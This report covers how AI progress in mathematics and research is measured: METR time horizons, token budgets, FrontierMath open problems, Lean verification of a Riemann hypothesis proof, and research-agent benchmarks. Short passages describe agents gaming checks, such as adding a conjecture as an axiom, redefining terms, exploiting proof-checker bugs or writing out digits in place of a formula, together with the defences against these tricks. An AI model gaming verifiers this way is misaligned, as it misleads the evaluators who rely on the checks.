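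METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. If growth continued at this rate, which is tenfold a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in about 22 months.

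### How reliable the horizons are

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. If all the human times were too short by the same factor, every horizon would also be too short by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

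Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to the strongest engineers. If it had, the long tasks would look too short relative to the others, which could also change the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian question another assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of human time increases difficulty for an AI system by the same amount. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead, and fitted it to the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fitting, the flexible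 curve scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

The correction mainly affects GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their more serious doubt is that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or become steep again for tasks longer than a day, in which case a step from 27 hours to 270 might be much smaller or larger than it looks on METR's chart.

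METR had addressed part of this before the critique appeared. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the tasks, and that correcting one error had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. It had also tried fitting a separate flexible curve for each model, but these curves did not predict better than the simpler fit. Nguyen and Fithian believe their flexible curve predicted better because all the models shared it.

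Horizons also depend on the kind of work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models, but warned against treating the horizons as universal constants. Horizons may be far shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

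Naam took the benchmark figures from a projection based on a different index, not from METR's own measurements, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a horizon measured on clearly specified tasks with automatic scoring is a poor guide to performance on messier work. It doesn't show that the horizon is wrong for tasks like those METR used.

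### Horizons at different budgets

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first but leaves enough tokens for short ones, so the fitted curve falls too early and the estimated horizon is too short. AISI measured this effect by calculating horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at several token limits. The best models' 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent frontier model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

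These are 80% horizons in cybersecurity, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's 50% horizons in software. But they show that a published horizon means little without its token limit.

By AISI's power law, 20 times as many tokens would allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only about sevenfold. The models must therefore have failed some long tasks for reasons other than a lack of tokens.

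For models released over the previous year, AISI's frontier trend was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Newer models gain more from a large budget on these tasks, so testing with a small budget underestimates their ability more than it does that of older models. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the small budget. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling time of 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

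An evaluator who keeps the same token limit for years can therefore understate the rate of progress. Raising the limit only for new models would overstate it, because part of the apparent progress would come from the larger budget. The fairest comparison is to fit the trend separately at several limits, applying each limit to all the models.

### Larger tasks and greater effort

Agents now use far more compute than they did a few years ago, which raises the question of whether progress depends on ever higher spending. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this question mixes up two reasons an agent may cost more. The agent may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more compute on a task of the same size.

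Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. An agent that does a one-hour task for $10 and a ten-hour task for $100 costs a tenth as much as the person in both cases. The second task costs more only because it involves more work. If it instead costs $100 for the agent to do the one-hour task reliably, the agent costs as much as the person. Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for this rise in cost relative to a person.

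The distinction matters for projections because an agent's cost can't keep rising relative to human cost for long. A developer can raise spending from a tenth of human cost to the full human cost, but beyond that most customers would do better to hire a person. An agent that takes on longer tasks at a constant tenth of human cost doesn't face this limit.

Redwood Research expects an agent's time horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first and then more slowly. In some areas where answers are easy to check, for example, doubling the horizon might then take eight times as much compute. Better models would keep the growth proportional up to longer tasks. Redwood Research suspects most progress in 2025 came from this, but its graphs use invented data, so the trend is a hypothesis.

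AISI's figures suggest that the token limit grew mostly because the tasks were longer, but also because the allowance per hour of human work nearly tripled. A limit of 2.5 million tokens for a 2-hour horizon is 1.25 million per hour of human work, while 50 million for a 14-hour horizon is about 3.6 million. The comparison is rough because many runs finish well below their limit.

### From short steps to long tasks

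The simplest way to predict success on a long task is to treat it as a chain of short ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability p^n. An agent that is 99% reliable on each step completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Its chance of completing the task falls below half once the task has 69 steps.

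Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of completing 100 steps to about 90%, and the agent can do 693 steps before its chance of completing them all falls to half. So a change that is barely visible on short tasks can have a large effect on long ones. A low score on long tasks also doesn't by itself mean that an agent has any special difficulty with them.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose to test for such a difficulty directly. The evaluator divides a long task into stages and runs the agent on each stage from a correct starting point. Multiplying the success rates gives the expected rate for the whole task, P_expected. The evaluator then lets the agent do the whole task without interruption, which gives P_observed, and calculates the horizon residual:

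Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 0.8^4, or 41%, of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, about a quarter of the predicted rate, the residual is about 1.4. A residual near zero would mean that ordinary errors explain the whole decline. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better on the whole task than predicted, perhaps because it notices and corrects mistakes.

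Peng and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's earlier work can make its later work harder. In ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same program, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair began from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures among agents building on their own changes, 318 of 663, were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

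The gap on SWE-Milestone, another software test, looks larger but is harder to interpret. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody had multiplied the separate scores along the chains of dependent milestones. Four dependent milestones at 80% each give an expected success rate of 41%, so ordinary errors accumulating along the chain could explain much of the gap.

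Zhao tested whether a step is equally difficult when it is part of a longer task. The study ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, using questions whose steps could be checked one by one. In every experiment, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when the task had twice as many steps. Much of this drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompts for longer tasks. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to research. Still, because of this effect, multiplying success rates measured on short tasks can give too high a prediction for longer ones.

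The prediction can also be much too low, because p^n assumes the agent never recovers from a mistake. Suppose a verifier catches every mistake and lets the agent retry each failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success. The chance of failing a step twice is 0.01%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. A colouring search or a Lean proof offers this kind of check at many points. An informal proof often doesn't, and a false lemma near the start can invalidate everything after it.

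Two simple models that make similar predictions for short tasks can make very different predictions for long ones. The table compares METR's curve with the continuous form of the p^n model, which assumes a constant chance of error per minute of human work. Both have a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

| Task length for a person | METR's curve with β = 1 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1 hour** | 89% | 92% |
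| **2 hours** | 80% | 84% |
| **8 hours** | 50% | 50% |
| **24 hours** | 25% | 12.5% |
| **80 hours** | 9% | 0.1% |

The two curves are hard to tell apart using data only up to eight hours, but their predictions for an 80-hour task differ by a factor of about 90. On the Project Euler problems, both curve shapes gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

METR's data fit a long-tailed curve better than a constant error rate. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, so the curve cannot support some analysts' conclusion that agents make fewer mistakes as a task goes on. Suppose agents have a 1% chance of failing at each step on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. At the first step, the average failure rate is 5.5%. By step 30, agents have failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the average rate among the remaining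 tasks is only about 1.5%, even though no task has become easier.

Running each task several times helps separate these explanations. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% they would expect if only the task's length and the model mattered. A predicted success rate of 9% on 80-hour tasks may therefore mean that the model reliably solves about one such task in eleven and never solves most of the others. Extra runs would then solve far fewer additional tasks than if the model had a 9% chance on every task.

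### Problems with no human completion time

For very long tasks, the time a human needs may no longer measure difficulty. Cotra points out that people usually divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces and share them among a team. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on a project of almost any size, although dividing the project well could itself take months. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year of work on a hard conjecture may be an exception, a single task that takes a year.

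An unsolved problem has no human time to enter into the formula, because METR calculates human times from successful attempts. The nearest substitutes are the guesses of Epoch AI's contributors, which ran up to ten years for the hardest problems in its collection. A guess can also be about the wrong task. No amount of human time would have been enough to prove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, because it was false, but an AI system could disprove it.

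Suppose, though, that a guess of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, is right and that AISI's power law holds in mathematics. If the first hour takes 5 million tokens, the problem would need about 5 billion tokens with an exponent of 0.7 and 100 billion with an exponent of 1. The uncertainty in the exponent alone changes the estimate by a factor of 20, and the guess of ten years adds more uncertainty. Such a range may help an evaluator rule out a budget of a million tokens, but it can't show that 100 billion would be enough.

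Projecting from small budgets works no better when every small run fails, because the evaluator has no successes from which to estimate where the curve steepens. A solution to a related problem can give a hint. OpenAI's staff moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem after others had solved the Euler problem, and the choice turned out well. They based it on a judgment about how the two problems were connected, which they could not have gotten from a curve of success against tokens or human time.

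## Choosing unsolved problems and checking the answers

When past results can't show whether a system will solve a particular open problem, evaluators have to let it try. They first need to choose problems that are worth the compute, and then work out whether a solution nobody has seen before is correct.

### Choosing the problems

A question can be open simply because few people have tried to answer it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved by then were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. A few, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous in their fields. A plain count of solved problems would not distinguish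 between the two groups.

Epoch AI had mathematicians judge the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* in advance. Working mathematicians proposed them, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of significance. Epoch AI leaned towards the lower tier when a problem could have belonged to more than one. The examples in the table come from the first 14 problems.

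| Tier | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderately interesting** | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | The book colouring task for any n |
| **Solid result** | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical result were this good | A family of algebraic surfaces with as many singular points as one likes |
| **Major advance** | The typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23 |
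| **Breakthrough** | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know | A method for deciding whether a knot comes undone if its string passes through itself once |

Contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem. The lowest estimate was two to four, and the highest was 50 to 100.

Such judgments sometimes need correcting. Epoch AI dropped one problem in March 2026 after deciding that a solution would not be publishable on its own, and another in July because it fell short of the lowest tier. The page for the March problem describes a solution by an AI system, so a sceptic might suspect that Epoch AI raised its standard after the system met it. Epoch AI had tried to prevent this suspicion by publishing its ratings and possible reservations about certain kinds of solution in advance.

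Some of the problems probably have no solution that the verifier could accept. By July the collection had grown to 50 problems, and Epoch AI guessed that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of them (roughly 5 to 20) were unsolvable. It left out problems that mathematicians generally believe have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. But it kept important problems on which opinion is divided, including one that amounts to disproving a major conjecture about four-dimensional shapes.

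It is harder to rule out that somebody has already done most of the work in a forgotten paper. A model may have read far more of the literature than any contributor, and Epoch AI said in advance that a solution relying on such a paper would be much weaker evidence of ability. In the editors' commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt thinks that some solutions may already be implicit in published work. Choosing problems carefully can't rule this out, because experts often can't tell how new a solution is until they have studied it. Adamczewski and Bloom add that most solutions to open problems combine existing ideas, so there is no sharp line between finding an answer and inventing one.

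### What a verifier tests

One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. In a 2-by-2 example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree in the first position and differ in the second. Mathematicians conjecture that such a grid exists for every multiple of four, and 668 was the smallest multiple for which nobody had found one.

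A grid solves this problem if each of its 446,224 entries is 1 or −1 and each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 places. A verifier can check the pairs with about 149 million comparisons, which a laptop can make in seconds. Trying every possible grid is infeasible, because the number of grids has more than 134,000 digits.

The book colouring task is harder to check because a submitted program has to work for every n. Epoch AI runs the program on values of n for which no colouring is known and an ordinary search would take too long. A program that passes almost certainly uses a general method, but it could still fail on some untested value. Epoch AI accepts strong numerical evidence like this because requiring a full proof would exclude many good problems.

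The warm-up versions show whether a model can follow the instructions and whether the verifier works. Order 428 would be a natural warm-up for the Hadamard problem, since mathematicians found a grid of that size in 2005. But a verifier that accepts a familiar solution may still reject a correct one in an unexpected form. In July Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough, including the knot problem, Epoch's original example of a breakthrough. A correct method for knots might, for instance, be too slow to finish on the test cases.

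Wrong answers can also pass. HorizonMath, another collection of open problems, includes some that require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate. Its program accepts a formula whose value matches the number to many digits. A model could pass by writing out the digits instead of finding a formula, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. Adamczewski and Bloom object that the result then depends on hand-made filters, each of which can fail in its own way.

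### Results and access

Epoch AI tests the leading companies' main models around the time they are released. When the full collection launched in July, each model got four runs per problem, with a million output tokens per run and tools for running programs and searching the web. Because these limits are low, a failure is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem.

The best-documented successes came from elsewhere. In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, crediting three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The day before, it had marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, although the mathematicians had worked with AI. To count a problem as solved by AI, Epoch AI required the core ideas to have come unambiguously from AI, and one of the mathematicians said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp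 line between the human and machine contributions.

This rule soon became hard to defend, because several more solutions came from people who directed an AI system closely but would probably have failed without it. In September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for such cases and suggested counting them as AI solutions in any analysis that allows only two categories. The same collaboration could therefore count as a human solution in August and an AI solution in September.

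Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but by September OpenAI was the only buyer. OpenAI had also paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI developed the open problems independently, with support from Schmidt Sciences, and owns them outright. A buyer must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor about any solution that a verifier accepts. The published condition covers only successes, so a company that solved one problem and failed on forty could disclose only the solution.

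Access to the verifier also lets a company's agents learn during a run whether they have succeeded. This could matter for problems whose verifiers took specialists a long time to build, but it hardly matters for the Hadamard problem, because a programmer could write an equivalent verifier in a few minutes.

### Questions with hidden answers

First Proof, a project by a team of mathematicians, avoids unsolvable questions by using ones that its contributors have already answered. The contributors came across these questions in their own research and had never published their proofs or posted them online, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The organisers also know that each question has a fairly short proof. However, such questions are scarce and may be too easy for the strongest systems.

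Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the pilot round in February 2026 had mixed results. AI companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, but outsiders could not see how those systems worked. The organisers graded the second round formally and tightened the rules by running the systems themselves and accepting only publicly available models. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part.

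The four systems produced 39 submissions on ten problems. Thirty paid experts, two or three per submission, reviewed them without knowing which system had written each proof. They also judged whether the proofs were new, clearly written and accurate in their citations. Like journal reviewers, they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. The organisers counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair.

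The best system, IMProofBench, solved six or seven of the ten problems. The score is uncertain because some proofs had flaws on the borderline between minor and serious. GPT-5.5 Pro by itself solved four or five. IMProofBench used the same model but could call other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The extra help may have led to about two more solutions, but ten problems are too few to measure this well.

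In 2025, Nie and colleagues built UQ, a collection of 500 unanswered Stack Exchange questions with no answer key. They started with a much larger pool and filtered it by features such as age, views and votes. Language models and human reviewers then removed questions that were unclear or too easy. This method takes little effort and finds questions that somebody wanted answered, but it reveals less about how hard experts have tried to answer them.

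UQ screens answers by having models check them for errors of fact and logic. A model may also guess the question from the answer alone and compare its guess with the original. Nie and colleagues combine repeated checks and can require all the verdicts to agree. The method relies on models being better at spotting a bad answer than at writing a good one. The best model's answers passed the screening for 15% of the questions, and human reviewers found that some of those answers were correct. An answer that passes can still be wrong, because models can share a misconception.

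### What a Lean proof establishes

Most mathematical research aims at general theorems, and no program can check a theorem about all numbers by testing them one by one. Experts can check such theorems, but slowly, so a second Epoch AI collection, FrontierMath Erdős, requires a proof in Lean.

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the system's basic assumptions. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem as written in the file follows from those axioms.

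People still have to confirm that this theorem is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a simple example. Suppose somebody writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

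Mistakes like this are especially dangerous in FrontierMath Erdős because an agent may either prove or disprove each conjecture, so it could "solve" a famous problem by refuting a badly written version of it. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult still open. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures already had Lean versions of 50. Epoch AI had AI write the other 18, and Bloom checked that these were faithful to the original conjectures.

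An agent might also try to cheat the check by adding the conjecture itself as an axiom, or by changing a definition used in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial. Epoch AI uses a program called Comparator to compare the agent's statement and its definitions with a trusted copy. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

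Epoch AI's constructions may have no answer, because the object an agent is asked to find may not exist. If there had been no Hadamard matrix of order 668, no agent could have passed the verifier. Accepting disproofs avoids this problem for Erdős conjectures, since an agent can disprove a false one. A conjecture might still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, but that risk is much more unusual.

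Proving a result in Lean takes a great deal of extra work. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean version had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite in a sentence. Scores on the Erdős set may therefore understate mathematical ability substantially. In the first official test, with $300 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures and four other models settled none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them through a large release of papers by OpenAI.

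The table compares the three ways of checking a solution.

| | Custom verifier | Lean proof | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a pass establishes** | The submitted object has the required properties, or the method works on the test cases | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Specialists found no serious error |
| **What can go wrong** | A faulty program, or a test weaker than the question | A statement that differs from the question, or a fault in the checking software | An error that every reader misses |
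| **Work for people** | Writing a program for each problem | Checking the statement and its definitions | Reading each new proof |
| **Main restriction** | Needs something concrete to test | Needs the relevant mathematics in Lean | Needs available specialists |

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an extreme test of Lean. He released it on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) observed that there was no conventional paper, only a four-page note. Just over a week before the release, the Xena post had listed what people should establish about any such proof: that its formal statement is right, that the files compile, that they prove this statement, and that the proof is valid. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026)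 certified all four on 21 November.

The statement was the part that people had to judge. The zeta function, written ζ(s), takes a complex number s, and the points where it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement fits in two lines:

For every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even integers, if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) is zero but the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns it one. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false without the condition s ≠ 1, for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a close reading of the formal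 statements, recounts that an early version lacked this condition until two mathematicians noticed the danger. The assigned value is in fact about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

Nobody wrote this statement to fit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, and specialists had examined it closely. Alpöge's release also proved four related statements, three of them about a wider family of functions. These were new, but the file that defines them takes only a few minutes to read.

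To compile the files, people only needed enough computing power. Anthropic's earlier formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the files compiled without errors and produced the same exported proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib.

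The kernel might contain a fault. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding faults in proof checkers during the year, and that people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless asked to. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a fault. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, also comes with a mathematical proof, based on standard set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem.

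In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports that the checker con-leche accepted the proof in about three minutes and another checker, nanoda, accepted it in 28. A third, lean4lean, stopped at its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. An evaluator who treated every failure to finish as a rejection would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

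*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate set of checks, which also passed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Six checkers had accepted it by the next day.

Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a guide for mathematicians, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further claims but had not yet proved any of them outright in ordinary mathematical language. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. That is enough for an evaluator who only needs to know whether a system succeeded, but mathematicians usually also want ideas they can use elsewhere.

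The Riemann hypothesis was also a favourable case because its statement is short and uses concepts that experts had already defined in Mathlib. The Xena post also discusses a less favourable case, the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it, but the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom had managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence, since a random mistake would probably make such a theorem false, but it can't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

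### Which problems the checks favour

Every low-effort method of checking answers suits some kinds of mathematics better than others. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* favours combinatorics and number theory, and questions that ask for an object or a method. Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have suited its format, since a single zero off the critical line is enough, but a proof would not. Lean can check both, but it is easier to use in fields whose basic concepts are already in Mathlib. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

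If AI systems are unusually good at finding mathematical objects, success on easily checked problems will exaggerate their ability in the rest of mathematics. Romik expected that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. This forecast proved wrong within months. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release (21%) have counterexamples as their main result. One of the release's general proofs, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is 199 pages long.

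This weakens the worry about counterexamples, but a broader worry about problem selection remains. OpenAI chose the problems it gave its model, and all of them were stated precisely enough for a proof to settle them. Neither collection directly tests work such as finding a fruitful question or building a new theory, which has no decisive check.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this compute at $100 to $1,000. Checking the manuscripts by traditional means would cost far more. First Proof's thirty experts spent two days together on 39 submissions. At that pace, they would need about 37 days for all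 722 manuscripts, or more if OpenAI's papers are longer or harder.

Lean can do part of this work, but only for results that have a complete formal proof. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42% and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to the Xena post, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with it did not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who counted Lean files would have overestimated how many main results a computer had verified.

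People have to check the other manuscripts by reading them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Nobody could have read most of the 722 papers closely in four days, so the 17 with known problems don't establish an error rate.

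The papers also depend on one another. One answers a famous question about whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62-page argument relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee would therefore have to check all three papers before accepting the answer.

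## Measuring progress in open-ended research

If an agent investigates how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, neither a verifier nor Lean can check its answer. Somebody has to judge whether the agent chose suitable experiments, actually ran them and drew conclusions that follow from the results. Two studies from late 2026 differ widely on how well agents do scientific research. In one, the best agent beat an expert's solution on 86 of 100 problems. In the other, nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met the standard that scientists had set.

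### Improving a working program

The test with the better results is the Research Entrance Exam (REE), described in Xuan's *REE* (2026). Its 100 problems come from active research in 23 scientific fields, and specialists reviewed each one. The agent receives a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. REE then scores the improved program against an established expert solution under comparable conditions. The final scoring uses tests the agent cannot see, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

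An invented example shows how such scoring can work. Suppose the starting program reconstructs medical images with an average error of 10 units, and the expert's program has an error of 5. To compare this problem with one about speed or energy use, the evaluator needs a scale without units, such as

score = ln(e_start / e_agent) / ln(e_start / e_expert)

where each e is the error of one program. The starting program scores 0 and the expert's scores 1. An agent that reduces the error to 6 scores 0.74, and one that reduces it to 4 scores 1.32.

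In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) recommends a similar log-ratio score because pass marks hide large differences. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best agents have different contest scores but tie when graded against the median human. When Hu reran another benchmark, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests measured but left out of the score.

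In REE, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Both passed the expert solution within two hours on average, so these percentages don't reflect most of the progress they made in the remaining ten hours. The percentages also depend on how good the expert solutions are. In *RE-Bench* (2025), an earlier set of seven machine learning tasks, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. If REE's solutions are as strong, most specialists couldn't match them in eight hours. But an established solution isn't necessarily the best possible, and its author may have had goals other than scoring well on REE's measure.

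### Writing a new paper

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked agents for a complete piece of research. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers, nearly always their own. As far as they knew, none had been published, and each would merit publication if done well. All the experiments could run on a computer. The agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper, code and experiment logs. It had internet access and no time limit. If it stopped early, the harness relaunched it for up to five rounds, until the agent judged its submission complete.

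About half of the tasks ask for a better method, such as a way of choosing measurements to reconstruct a function faster than two existing techniques. The others are exploratory. One is based on a paper that describes how to use a quantum computer to calculate a Berry phase, a quantity physicists use to classify materials. The agent has to find out how much realistic hardware noise the method can tolerate before its output fails. It has no score to raise, and it has to work out which experiment would answer the question before running anything.

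The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, which are lists of specific questions for a grader, and the scientists made 112 edits. The questions fall into three groups. Integrity covers whether the work is honest and traceable, completeness whether all the required files are there, and sufficiency whether the research meets the scientist's standard. For group k, the score is

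p_k = conditions met in group k / all conditions in group k

A submission was valid only if p_k was 1 for all three groups. The agents received every condition in advance in the task description. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if the model judged it met at least three times.

| Agent | Submissions passing the integrity check | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met |
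|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| **The other six** | None | 54–67% | 44–71% |

Only one of the 135 submissions was complete, and none met the scientist's standard in full. A score of zero is likely when submissions must meet every condition. If a rubric had 20 conditions and an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted submissions that met at least 90% of the conditions in a group. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra reached the scientist's standard on 4 of 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 each. The strict rule explains why the result was exactly zero, but the agents also did poorly under the milder rule.

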